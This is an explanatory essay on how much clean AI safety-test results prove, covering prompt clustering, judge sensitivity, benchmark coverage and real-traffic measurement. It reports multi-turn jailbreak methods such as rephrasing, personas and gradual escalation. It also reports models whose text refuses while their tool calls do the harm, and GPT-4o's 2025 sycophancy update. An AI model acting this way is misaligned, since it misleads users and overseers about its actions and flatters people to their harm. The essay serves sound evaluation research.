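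Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model instead. It gives each family its own harm rate, drawn from a Beta distribution, and treats the prompts within a family as independent once that rate is fixed. With settings *a* and *b*, the average harm rate is a/(a + b), as before, and the correlation within a family is 1/(a + b + 1). A family of *m* prompts comes out clean with probability

b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + m − 1)/(a + b + m − 1).

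The tester calculates the chance that the whole test is clean by raising the chance that one family is clean to the power of the number of families. The upper bound is the average harm rate at which the chance of a clean test falls to 5 percent, with the correlation held fixed. The table compares the two methods for a clean run of 1,000 prompts.

| Families | *ρ* | Effective sample size | Bound if put into the exact formula | Bound from the beta-binomial model |
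|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.30% |
| 100 families of 10 | 0.1 | 526 | 0.57% | 0.43% |
| 40 families of 25 | 0.1 | 294 | 1.01% | 0.61% |
| 100 families of 10 | 0.5 | 182 | 1.63% | 1.02% |
| 100 families of 10 | 1 | 100 | 2.95% | 2.95% |

In the middle rows, the shortcut makes the bound between a third and two thirds too high. This is cautious, but it makes the test look like weaker evidence than it is. Clustering weakens a clean result under both methods.

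The harder problem is finding a value for *ρ*. Under Kaur's reporting template, developers should estimate it from the run or state an upper limit. They can't estimate it from a clean run, because *ρ* describes whether failures come in groups and a clean run has no failures. The tester could use a value from an earlier model that failed more often on the same prompts, although the new model's failures may be grouped differently. Or the tester could assume the worst and count families instead of prompts. That requires no statistical model, but outsiders can do it only if the benchmark's makers publish which prompts share a template.

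### Answers, prompts and users

Repeated answers to one prompt are also a family. Kaur illustrates the confusion this can cause with Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, a 2023 model. Anthropic tested it on 328 prompts held out of training, and for four of them the model gave a response that was judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Four out of 328 is 1.2 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 0.33 to 3.09 percent. But Anthropic drew five responses to each prompt, so 1,640 responses were judged, while the four failures are a count of prompts.

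Users receive individual responses, so a claim about real use needs the rate per response, which the card doesn't give. If a prompt counted as a failure when any of its five responses was harmful, the four failed prompts produced between 4 and 20 harmful responses, or 0.24 to 1.2 percent of all responses. If Anthropic used another rule, that range may be wrong. The card reports that one of the four prompts disrupted the model in about half of its sampled responses, a sign that responses to the same prompt are strongly correlated.

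The same design would leave a clean result ambiguous. With no harmful responses among the 1,640, the upper bound on the rate per response would be 0.18 percent if the five responses to a prompt were independent, and 0.91 percent if they always had the same outcome. A tester who wants to bound this rate with 1,640 responses would do better to use 1,640 different prompts, with one response each.

A rate per user differs from a rate per response because it depends on how harmful responses are spread across users. Suppose 0.1 percent of responses are harmful and each user sends 100 messages. If the harmful responses are spread at random, 9.5 percent of users will receive at least one. If they all go to one kind of user, perhaps people who write in a language that the safety training neglected, 0.1 percent of users may receive only harmful responses. The rate per response is the same in both cases,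 but a developer would need to address them very differently.

A test that takes one response per prompt can easily be clean even when a persistent user would get harmful responses, because a small chance per response becomes a large one with enough attempts, as in the earlier example of 392 draws. If each of 500 prompts has a 0.1 percent chance of a harmful response, the test has a 61 percent chance of coming out clean. Yet someone who sent every prompt 392 times would get at least one harmful response to about a third of them. At 0.6 percent per response, the highest rate that 500 clean trials allow, they would get one to about 90 percent of the prompts.

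These figures assume that the risk is spread evenly across prompts. If it is instead concentrated in 0.6 percent of prompts that always fail, asking again would make no difference. One response per prompt cannot distinguish these possibilities, so a tester worried about persistent users has to sample the same prompts many times.

Chouldechova and colleagues found that changing a model's settings can change how risk is spread across requests while barely changing the average. They gave 100 malicious requests to two versions of Llama 2 and drew 49 responses to each request under each of 49 settings for how the model chooses its words. The average success rate per response stayed near 20 percent except at the highest temperatures. But as the temperature increased, many requests became less likely to succeed on a given attempt, while others went from almost no chance to a small one. The share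 of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts therefore rose.

Comparing two attack methods can be meaningless if one success rate is based on a single response to each request and the other on a response picked from many. An earlier study reported an 89 percent success rate for its attack method and 31 percent for a rival method. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the 89 percent came from picking the most promising of 392 responses to each request, while the rival method was allowed only one response.

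Agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools, can also behave differently from one run to the next. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) ran a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model repeatedly on 20 workplace tasks. The model did damage on three of them, in 12, 10 and 4 of 16 runs. A single run of the third of these tasks would have shown no damage about three times out of four. Several other tasks showed no damage in eight runs each, which is compatible with a damage rate of up to 36.9 percent by the paper's two-sided interval, or 31 percent by the one-sided bound.

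Some developers now use whole conversations as the unit. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* describes about 4,100 simulated sessions with Claude Sonnet 5.5, which another AI model reviewed for eight kinds of misleading behaviour. This test covered honesty and not a category of harm, but it raises the same issue of units, because a rate per session can't be compared with a rate per response unless the reader knows how long the sessions were.

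### What the judge misses

Whatever the unit, somebody has to decide which outcomes are harmful. Let *S* be the judge's sensitivity, the share of harmful responses that it flags, and let *F* be its false-positive rate, the share of harmless responses that it flags by mistake. If the true harm rate is *p*, the expected measured rate is

S × p + F × (1 − p).

The first part covers correct flags and the second covers false alarms. Chouldechova and colleagues use this equation to show how a judge can make two equally safe systems look different. In their example, both systems have a true rate of 50 percent, and the judge is right about 80 percent of the responses from each. But its mix of mistakes differs between the systems, so the expected measured rates are 46 and 60 percent.

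For a clean result, the false alarms drop out. They can only make a run with no flags less likely, so a cautious tester can ignore them and treat *S* × *p* as the chance of a flag on each trial. The upper bound on the true harm rate is then the ordinary bound divided by the sensitivity:

p = (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / S.

When a judge flags nothing in 1,000 independent trials, the upper bound on the model's harm rate depends on the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of harmful responses it catches. The bound is 0.30 percent if the judge catches all of them, 0.37 percent at a sensitivity of 80 percent, and about 1 percent at a sensitivity of 30 percent. A judge with zero sensitivity would pass every harmful response, so its clean results would set no bound.

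In recent measurements, automated judges varied widely in the share of harmful responses they caught. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared automated judges with the majority verdicts of human labellers on 596 responses from HarmBench, a widely used safety benchmark. A classifier built for the purpose caught 97.4 percent of the harmful responses, while three general-purpose language models caught between 6 and 65 percent. When these models did flag a response, they were right 81 to 94 percent of the time. A tester who checked only the flagged responses would therefore have thought the models fairly reliable, and a clean result has no flagged responses to check.

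Cruder judges can be less accurate. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) tested a detector that looks for fixed strings of text. It labelled under 1 percent of responses unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones, so a nearly clean score could have been due entirely to the detector's errors.

Published error rates can also be calculated with the wrong denominator. For *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two safety experts labelled 270 responses and found 26 harmful ones that the automated judge had passed. The paper's other figures imply that about 195 of the responses were harmful, so the judge missed about 13 percent of the harmful ones, which is a sensitivity of about 87 percent. The paper instead divides the 26 by all 270 responses, including the harmless ones. This gives the false-negative rate of 9.6 percent from which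 it concludes that the judge misses one violation in ten.

The way researchers choose responses for human checking can make a judge's error rate look much smaller than it is. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) sampled 100 responses that a GPT-4o-mini judge had called unsafe and 100 that it had called safe. Human labellers found 112 of the 200 unsafe and agreed with the judge on 93 percent, so the judge must have been wrong about 13 of the responses it called safe and one that it called unsafe.

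Within this sample, the judge caught 99 of 112 harmful responses, or 88 percent. However, half the sample was deliberately drawn from responses the judge had labeled "unsafe." If the judge had flagged only 10 percent of all responses, with the same error rates among flagged and unflagged responses as in the sample, it would have caught 99 harmful responses and missed 117 out of every 1,000 responses, for a sensitivity of 46 percent. The paper describes its harm rates as mild underestimates, but they may be more than mild if the judge flagged a small share of responses overall.

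Other judges mistake safe responses for harmful ones. The judge in *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on making audio models refuse harmful requests, caught 183 of 186 unsafe responses but also flagged 43 of 314 safe ones. For *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), people read 1,435 responses to ten harmless prompts and found 45 that were harmful. The automated judges had flagged 352, so at least 307 of the flags were false.

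With judges like these, even a perfectly safe model would almost never get through 1,000 trials without a flag, so a developer would need people to review the flags and discard the false ones. If no flags remain, the result supports an upper bound close to 0.30 percent, provided that the reviewers, after dismissing a hundred false alarms, don't dismiss a real failure too.

| Judge | Sensitivity in the human check | Upper bound after 1,000 trials with no harmful response found |
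|---|---|---|
| Judge in *SARSteer*, after review of its flags | 98% | 0.30% |
| Dedicated classifier tested by Gao | 97% | 0.31% |
| Judge in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | 87% | 0.34% |
| Best general-purpose model tested by Gao | 65% | 0.46% |
| Worst general-purpose model tested by Gao | 6% | 5.0% |

The first four bounds are close together. A judge that misses a third of harmful responses weakens a clean result less than 100 families of identical prompts would. But the figure used for the judge's sensitivity has to be accurate for the responses being judged, and there are several reasons to doubt that a published figure will be.

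A language model judge's sensitivity can vary by harm category. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, found language models more reliable at spotting overt harm such as violence than at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. A developer who reports each category separately therefore needs to estimate the judge's sensitivity for each one.

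The kind of prompt also affects how accurate judges are. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on responses to adversarial prompts. These responses can be distorted and unlike the examples the judges learned from. Many judges did little better than random guessing, and the results depended heavily on which model had written the responses. If a judge is as likely to flag a harmless response as a harmful one, its verdicts carry no information about the harm rate. Gao also found that putting harmless framing around an unchanged harmful response reversed every general-purpose judge's verdict at least 57 percent of the time.

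A well-trained model's remaining failures may also be harder to spot than those in a typical validation set. The 26 missed responses in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* involved subtle harm. If training has removed a model's blatant failures and left the subtle ones, the judge's sensitivity on that model will be lower than the published figure.

Statisticians have a standard correction for judge error, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) both apply it to language models. It solves the equation for the expected measured rate to recover the true one:

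true rate = (measured rate − F) / (S − F).

Correcting the measured rate for the judge's errors works well for ordinary rates but breaks down for a clean result. If the measured rate is zero, the judge's sensitivity is 80 percent and its false-positive rate is 1 percent, the corrected harm rate is minus 1.3 percent, which is impossible but useful as a warning. A judge with that false-positive rate should raise about ten false alarms in 1,000 harmless responses, and the chance of it raising none is about 1 in 23,000. If no flags appear, the judge's error rates on these responses must differ from the ones measured earlier, or the judge wasn't working. A tester can check the judge by adding some known harmful responses to the batch.

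*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes two other weaknesses of the correction. The correction becomes unstable when *S* and *F* are close together, and reusing one set of error rates for several models assumes the judge makes the same errors on all of them.

The judge's sensitivity is an estimate too. If a judge catches 40 of 50 known harmful responses, its sensitivity could be as low as 68 percent at 95 percent confidence. With that value, the bound for 1,000 clean trials is 0.44 percent instead of 0.37 percent. Since either estimate could be wrong, the combined bound is only guaranteed to have 90 percent confidence.

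Judges also sometimes give no verdict. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) compared safety judges on 35,508 responses in Chinese, and one judge, NeMoGuard, returned 625 "unknown" labels. That is under 2 percent of the total, but even a share that small matters for a clean result. If a judge clears 985 responses and can't decide on 15, the true harm rate in the sample could be as high as 1.5 percent, five times the 0.3 percent bound for 1,000 clean trials. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) rightly reports the share of cases that received a verdict and never counts an abstention as "no harm".

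For a test of 1,000 responses, the simplest remedy is to have people read them all. Human readers disagree too, but the developer would no longer depend on an automated judge's sensitivity. In larger tests this is too expensive, so the developer has to read a random sample of the responses that the judge passed.

### Models that are harmless because they fail at the task

Even a perfect judge would pass a model that misunderstood a harmful request or tried to carry it out and failed. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this might explain a good score. It gave 30 models 21 ordinary office tools and 108 unethical workplace requests, such as hiding female applicants from a recruiter. It varied the language, system prompt and social pressure across 194,400 trials.

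Their judge read both the model's final text and its tool use, because the two can conflict. In 8.57 percent of the cases with a substantive tool call, the judge found a refusal or an ethical objection alongside a harmful action. For Llama 4 Scout, 137 of 231 harmful actions came with such a refusal or objection. A judge that read only the text and took these statements at face value would have caught at most 94 of the 231, or 41 percent. The exact shares are uncertain because one author checked 83 cases in Portuguese and found that only two thirds of the ones the judge had classified as mixing a refusal or objection with a harmful action were classified correctly.

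To distinguish models that held back from models that couldn't do the task, Bonás and colleagues paired 11 of the harmful requests with legitimate ones that use the same kind of tool. In one pair, the harmful request is to pay a bribe and the legitimate one is to pay an authorised invoice. They tested the legitimate requests on 30 models, in five languages and with two system prompts, for a total of 3,300 trials. A legitimate request counted as completed only if the model called the right tool with the right details, such as the correct amount and accounts.

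The models completed 82.8 percent of the legitimate requests. They acted harmfully on 9.48 percent of all the harmful counterparts, and on 9.92 percent of those where they had also completed the legitimate request. Across the whole group, then, incompetence hardly affected the harm rate. (Five of the models had helped in developing the scoring; without them, the figures are 11.0 and 11.2 percent.)

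The controls matter more for individual models. Ten of the 30 took no harmful actions in their 110 paired trials, but they completed between 51 and 110 legitimate requests each. Across all 30 models, in 525 of the 2,987 cases where a model avoided harm, it had not shown that it could do the legitimate version of the task. The table shows some of the contrasts.

| Model | Legitimate requests completed | Harmful actions, all pairs | Harmful actions where the legitimate request was completed |
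|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 110 | 0 of 110 | 0 of 110 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 61 of 110 | 0 of 110 | 0 of 61 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51 of 110 | 0 of 110 | 0 of 51 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 81 of 110 | 3 of 110 | 0 of 81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22 of 110 | 22 of 110 | 4 of 22 |

If the trials were independent, Gemini's result would put its harm rate on such requests below 2.7 percent. The bound would be 4.8 percent for Claude Haiku and 5.7 percent for DeepSeek, counting only pairs in which the model completed the legitimate request. But each model's 110 trials come from only 11 requests, each repeated in five languages and under two system prompts. If a model always treated the ten versions of a request alike, even Gemini's perfect record would amount to only 11 independent trials, and the upper bound on its harm rate would be 24 percent.

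A model's failure on a control, the legitimate version of a harmful request, is also weak evidence that it couldn't have carried out the harmful version. Claude Haiku may have refused some legitimate requests out of caution or asked a question first, and neither counts as completion. The paired requests also differ in more than their ethics, so a model that fails to pay an invoice can still pay a bribe. Llama 3.1 8B failed 88 of the legitimate requests and still acted harmfully on 18 of their harmful counterparts.

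This makes it risky to use the controls as a filter. GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B acted harmfully three times in 110 trials, all in pairs where it had not completed the legitimate request. If its developer reported only the filtered figure, the result would be 0 in 81, which leaves out three real failures. Bonás and colleagues publish both counts, and any developer who uses benign controls should do the same.

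## Whether the test prompts represent real use

At best, 1,000 clean answers show that the harm rate is below 0.30 percent, and only for prompts from the same source as the test prompts. Kaur notes that a model's failures may lie in requests the test hardly covers, so the developer needs a further assumption about how the test prompts relate to real messages.

The assumption can be about coverage. Say that 98 percent of the real messages in a category resemble the test prompts closely enough for the 0.3 percent bound to apply, and the other 2 percent are unlike any test prompt. The developer has no evidence about that 2 percent, so the model might fail on all of it. The highest harm rate in real use is then

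0.98 × 0.3% + 0.02 × 100% = 2.3%.

Almost all of this bound comes from the untested messages, so adding prompts from the same source hardly lowers it. The table shows how the bound depends on the share of real messages that the test doesn't cover.

| Share of real messages unlike any test prompt | Bound after 1,000 clean trials | Bound after 10,000 clean trials | Bound after 1,000, if the model fails on at most a tenth of the untested messages |
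|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% | 0.03% | 0.30% |
| 0.5% | 0.80% | 0.53% | 0.35% |
| 2% | 2.3% | 2.0% | 0.49% |
| 10% | 10.3% | 10.0% | 1.3% |

The last column is much more reassuring, but the developer would need evidence from outside the test to justify it. The share of untested messages is also an estimate. If someone read 1,000 real messages picked at random and found 20 that were unlike the test prompts, the true share could be as high as 2.9 percent at 95 percent confidence. That person would also be judging similarity by wording and subject, but the similarity that matters is whether the model treats the messages alike.

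A test can include every kind of real message and still have the proportions wrong. If no kind is more than ten times as common in real use as in the test, the harm rate in real use is at most ten times the rate on the test prompts, so the bound rises from 0.3 to 3 percent. A model would reach that limit if it failed on only one kind of message, 30 percent of the time, and that kind made up 1 percent of the test and 10 percent of real use. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, a review of 210 benchmarks, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) suggest a safety margin for gaps like these, similar to the multiplying factors that engineers use. A clean run doesn't show whether a factor of ten is enough.

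### How far benchmarks are from ordinary messages

Kaur tried to measure how much test prompts differ from real use by comparing two benchmarks of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Her first measure scores the similarity of two texts by the words they share, with more weight on unusual words. Her second uses a small neural network that converts each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. The average similarity between benchmark prompts was 0.18 on the first measure and 0.19 on the second. Their similarity to the real queries was less than a third as high, at 0.057 and 0.055.

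These numbers are weaker evidence than they look. Kaur doesn't report how similar the real queries are to each other, and that similarity may also be low, since people ask chatbots about everything from recipes to tax returns. She also calculated distances between whole collections of prompts, and the two benchmarks were about as far from each other (0.014 to 0.022) as from the real queries (0.014 to 0.020). Distances like these don't suggest much redundancy, although Kaur describes the benchmarks as samples from a narrow and partly redundant region. They do support her more modest point that a developer can't assume the two benchmarks combined represent real use.

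The comparison is also too broad for a claim about one harm category. A list of harmful requests ought to look different from everyday chat. To make a claim about self-harm, a developer needs to know whether the test's self-harm prompts resemble what people write to the chatbot about self-harm, and an average over all subjects doesn't show that.

Kaur also acknowledges that her real queries represent only ordinary use. Real traffic includes attempted misuse and deliberate attacks, some of them in code, in other languages or disguised as role-play. A benchmark that is far from ordinary chat could still be close to real attacks, as its designers intend. Checking this would require a large collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of no public one. She would rather the field build one than enlarge its benchmarks.

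It is easier to show that benchmarks differ from real use in format. In the review by Yu and colleagues, 68 percent of the benchmarks test only one prompt and one response at a time, and 89 percent use a fixed dataset. Chatbot users ask follow-up questions, come back to a subject and rephrase what they said.

### Conversations, rewordings and other languages

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a study for the networking company Cisco, tested the effect of conversation on 15 commercial models. Each model received 2,006 single prompts. The researchers also ran 1,456 conversations across the 15 models, in which the attacker could respond to a refusal by rephrasing the request, adopting a persona, splitting the task into parts or escalating gradually. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded for eight of the 15 models.

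| Model | Single prompts | Attacks in conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

Testers cannot run single prompts and apply a fixed correction to get the harm rate in conversation, because the effect of conversation varies by model. The rate rose ninefold for GPT-5.4 but fell to less than a quarter of its single-prompt level for Nova 2 Lite, which had one of the higher rates on single prompts and the lowest of all 15 models in conversation. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* reports that an earlier Cisco study of eight open models found a more uniform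 pattern, with rates two to ten times higher in conversation.

The two Grok entries are the same model with one setting changed. When the researchers turned on reasoning, which lets the model work through a problem before it answers, the rate in conversation fell by about half. A customer using a product built on the model may not know which result applies.

No model in the study had a clean result on single prompts, so the study doesn't show directly how much a clean result proves. But at Claude Opus 4.5's single-prompt failure rate of 2.2 percent, a category with 40 independent prompts would come out clean about 41 percent of the time. A developer could then publish that clean result for a model that gave way to one in nine attacks in conversation.

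The percentages are not estimates of harm in real use. Cisco sells AI security products, and its researchers chose many of the prompts because they often succeed. They tested the models without the filters and system prompts that a finished product would have. The two tests also appear to use different requests, so conversation may not explain the whole difference in their results. The rates in conversation are percentages of attacks, and each conversation contained about 4.8 attacks on average. If the conversations were divided equally among the models, Claude Opus 4.5 had about 52 failures in 97 conversations, so between 11 and 54 percent of its conversations contained at least one failure, depending on how the failures were grouped.

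Long conversations can cause failures even when no one is attacking the model. OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* that it was strengthening its safeguards to keep them reliable in long conversations. It was also studying what happens when a person expresses suicidal intent in one chat and later starts another.

Real messages are also worded differently from test prompts. Angell and colleagues showed in their work on Phi-4 that even an innocent rewording can greatly raise the chance of a harmful answer. Conley and Chang found that light paraphrasing succeeded in 29 percent of attempts across their 15 models, the second-highest rate of any single-prompt technique. We can't tell from that figure alone how much the paraphrasing contributed, because the underlying prompts were already hard.

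Kaur distinguishes between behavioural safety, where a model refuses particular formulations, and structural safety, where it avoids the harm however the request is phrased. Only structural safety would justify extending a clean result to new wordings. She recommends that developers report how consistently a model behaves across rewordings, and how often it fails against families of attacks excluded from its training. Testers can also choose a rewording at random for every trial. A clean run then puts an upper limit on the average harm rate across all the rewordings, though a single rewording that produces harm could still be common among real users.

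The language of a prompt can matter as much as its wording. AILuminate's grade bands imply a reference score on weapons prompts of about 60 percent in the Chinese demo and 24 percent in English, though language may not be the only reason for the gap. A developer who tests only in English has no direct evidence about other languages. If a fifth of the self-harm messages to a chatbot are in languages that the test left out, a clean run of 1,000 English prompts leaves a worst-case bound of just over 20 percent on the harm rate across all those messages.

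### Prompts that developers have already seen

Even the bound for the benchmark's own kind of prompt can be too low if the model was trained on the prompts. Developers train models on text from the internet, which includes published benchmarks. Yu and colleagues warn that training data may include test examples that developers believed they had held back. If a model has memorized refusals to 900 of 1,000 published prompts, only the other 100 give useful evidence. After a clean run, the upper bound should then be about 3 percent, but a tester who didn't know about the memorization would report 0.3 percent.

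Developers can cause the same problem deliberately, with good intentions. If a model fails on 20 of 1,000 prompts, they will naturally train it until it handles all 20 correctly and then repeat the test. The second result will be clean whether the model learned a general lesson, which would lower its harm rate, or only those 20 wordings, which would leave the rate on new prompts of the same kind at about 2 percent. A fresh set of 1,000 such prompts would distinguish the two cases, because a model with a 2 percent harm rate would almost certainly fail at least one.

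A benchmark on which nearly every model scores close to the maximum is hard to interpret for the same reason. The models may have become safer, or their developers may have trained on the prompts. Both have probably happened with SimpleSafetyTests. A modern model can refuse its prompts without special preparation.

With a hidden set, such as AILuminate's official one, test results can again indicate how a model responds to other prompts of the same kind. Kaur wants independent bodies to maintain such sets under controlled access. Yu and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers check for contamination and track how long a set stays valid.

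Hiding the prompts does not make a test more like real use. If the same suppliers write the public and hidden prompts to the same instructions, both sets will leave out the same things. Hidden prompts also become less secret with use, because a tester has to send them to the system, and if the developer runs that system, its logs will contain them. Repeated attempts also make a pass weaker evidence of a low harm rate. A version with a harm rate of 0.3 percent has a 5 percent chance of passing all 1,000 hidden prompts. If a developer submits ten such versions, each of which fails on different prompts, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one passes. The organisation that holds the prompts therefore needs to limit the number of attempts or publish every attempt.

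### Weighting results by what people ask

If the proportions in a test are wrong, the tester can correct them afterwards. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying a model's failure rate in each category by the share of real messages that belong to it:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence.

They took refusal rates from AIR 2024, a benchmark based on government regulations and company policies, and prevalence from WildChat, a public collection of about a million real exchanges with chatbots. The results below for Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024, come from the paper's appendix because the table in the main text mixes up the figures for violence and sexual content.

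| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real messages | Estimated frequency of harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 in 90,000 messages |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 1 in 15,000 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1 in 830 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 1 in 87 |

The model's refusal rates for violence and sexual content are only four percentage points apart, but it would give about ten times as many harmful answers about sex as about violence, because people ask about sex more often. Yu and colleagues present this as an illustration, and note that WildChat is not a random sample of chatbot users and that frequency doesn't measure severity. Their formula also counts every non-refusal as harmful, though some of those answers will have been harmless.

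The same method works for a clean result if the upper bound replaces the failure rate. After 1,000 clean trials on self-harm, multiplying the bound of 0.3 percent by a prevalence of 0.05 percent gives at most one harmful answer about self-harm in 670,000 messages. That rate is so low mainly because few messages concern self-harm. A person in crisis still faces a harm rate of up to 0.3 percent per message, so a developer who publishes the weighted figure should publish the unweighted one next to it.

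Weighting corrects the balance between categories but not within them. It assumes that the benchmark's self-harm prompts are as difficult, on average, as the self-harm messages people send. It also assumes that only messages in the category draw harmful answers. Yu and colleagues describe research that casts doubt on both assumptions. Prompts that shared the label "violent wrongdoing" included distinct groups, such as operational planning and fiction, and some harmless-looking prompts drew harmful responses.

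As an alternative, Yu and colleagues suggest building the benchmark from the start with the same mix of subjects as real use. For rare subjects, this takes a very large sample. If 0.05 percent of messages concern self-harm, a random sample of 1,000 messages will usually contain one such message or none, and a tester who wants 1,000 of them will need to sort through about two million messages.

Yu and colleagues also built a small benchmark of how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental health problems. They combined the test results with survey data on how common each problem is and how many teenagers use each product. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate responses 12.5 percent of the time. But the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times greater for GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because Yu and colleagues assigned ChatGPT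 59 percent of use and Claude 3 percent. A public health agency might want the burden estimate, but a parent choosing between the two products would want the failure rates. Both depend on an automated judge that matched an expert on 77 percent of 30 responses.

### Writing down the source of the prompts

Another approach is to define the source of prompts exactly, so that it is clear what the bound covers. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for this. The tester writes a program that describes a family of situations as a network of linked items and states the probability of choosing each item. Each run picks items at random, turns them into a prompt, sends the prompt to the model and records a judge's verdict. After a set number of runs, the program calculates a confidence interval.

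In a test of harmful conversations, the network consists of questions, with links between those that have related meanings. For each trial, the program chooses a new random path through the network and asks the questions along it in order. Each path counts as one trial, so a conversation with three harmful answers is one failure. The random choice makes the trials independent by design. It also means there is no fixed list of prompts for a model to memorise, although the model could still learn the templates.

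A precise result can apply only to the conditions tested. Chaudhary and colleagues showed simulated road scenes to Qwen2-VL, a model that interprets images, and asked whether a right turn was possible. The correct answer was always yes. The model was right about 83 percent of the time in clear weather, with a 95 percent interval of 78 to 88 percent, and 6 percent of the time in heavy rain, with an interval of 3 to 10 percent. The errors were on the side of caution, so they might not have caused a crash. But a tester who used only clear scenes would have had a correct interval for clear weather and missed the much lower accuracy in heavy rain.

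The language can also use more information than one yes-or-no verdict per prompt. In a privacy test, Chaudhary and colleagues used a separate program to calculate lower and upper limits on the probability that a model would keep an email address private, taking into account all the answers it could give to a prompt. They then combined the limits from 50 prompts and averaged the results over ten tests. The probability of keeping the address private was between 39 and 90 percent for Llama 3.2 and between 52 and 76 percent for Qwen 3. Even with so much computation, these intervals are wide because the program can't examine every possible answer, which leaves a gap between the limits for each prompt, and because 50 prompts is a small sample.

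When the researchers sampled one answer per prompt and counted failures in the usual way, both models got a much better and narrower interval, 94 to 99 percent. The two methods measure different things, because the sampled answers came from the models' default settings, while the calculated limits cover anything the models could generate. The sample was probably also larger, since 50 trials can't produce an interval of 94 to 99 percent. Even so, Qwen's calculated upper limit of 76 percent means it has at least a 24 percent chance of revealing the address, which someone who saw only the sampled result would not expect.

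Chaudhary and colleagues' programs define precisely how test prompts are produced, but the tester chooses the templates and probabilities, so the prompts may be very different from what people write. But because the program is readable, a critic can point to what it leaves out and add it.

### Measuring harm in real traffic

A developer with many users can examine real conversations instead of relying on test prompts to represent them. The bound then applies to actual use, as long as the sample is random and next month's users resemble this month's. OpenAI's experience with ChatGPT shows that this works only if the developer checks the conversations for the right fault.

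OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was too agreeable, endorsing users' doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday.

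OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released the update. Offline evaluations, which are tests on prepared prompts, generally looked good. None of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block one dealt mostly with malicious users. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the quantitative results were positive.

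Those numbers included results from a trial with a small group of real users, so unrepresentative prompts can't be the whole explanation. The trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between responses and patterns of use. People tend to like a model that agrees with them, so the fault looked like an improvement on these measures. OpenAI had real traffic but no judge for this kind of harm. An accurate, clean result in the categories it did test would have given no warning of the fault.

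Six months later, OpenAI published figures from real traffic in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It estimated that 0.15 percent of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05 percent of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The 0.05 percent figure matches the WildChat estimate for self-harm, though the definitions and users differ. For psychosis or mania, the estimates were 0.07 percent of users and 0.01 percent of messages.

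OpenAI also compared an updated GPT-5 with the version from August 2025, in real traffic and on more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations in each area. The offline reductions in the table are calculated from OpenAI's published scores.

| Area | Undesired responses offline, before and after | Reduction offline | Estimated reduction in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 73% to 8% | 89% | 65% |
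| Self-harm and suicide | 23% to 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% to 3% | 94% | about 80% |

In two of the three areas, the improvement looked considerably larger offline, perhaps partly because of how OpenAI chose the test cases. These evaluations belong to a set that OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* calls Production Benchmarks, which the company built around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well. The old model was bound to score badly on them, so even a new model with the same overall harm rate but different weak points would have appeared better.

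OpenAI points out that error rates on its Production Benchmarks don't represent average traffic. The test cases were chosen because they were hard for an earlier model. A clean run on them still supports an upper limit on the harm rate in real use, provided that every kind of real conversation is at least as easy for the new model as the test cases are. That condition may fail, because other cases may be harder for the new model.

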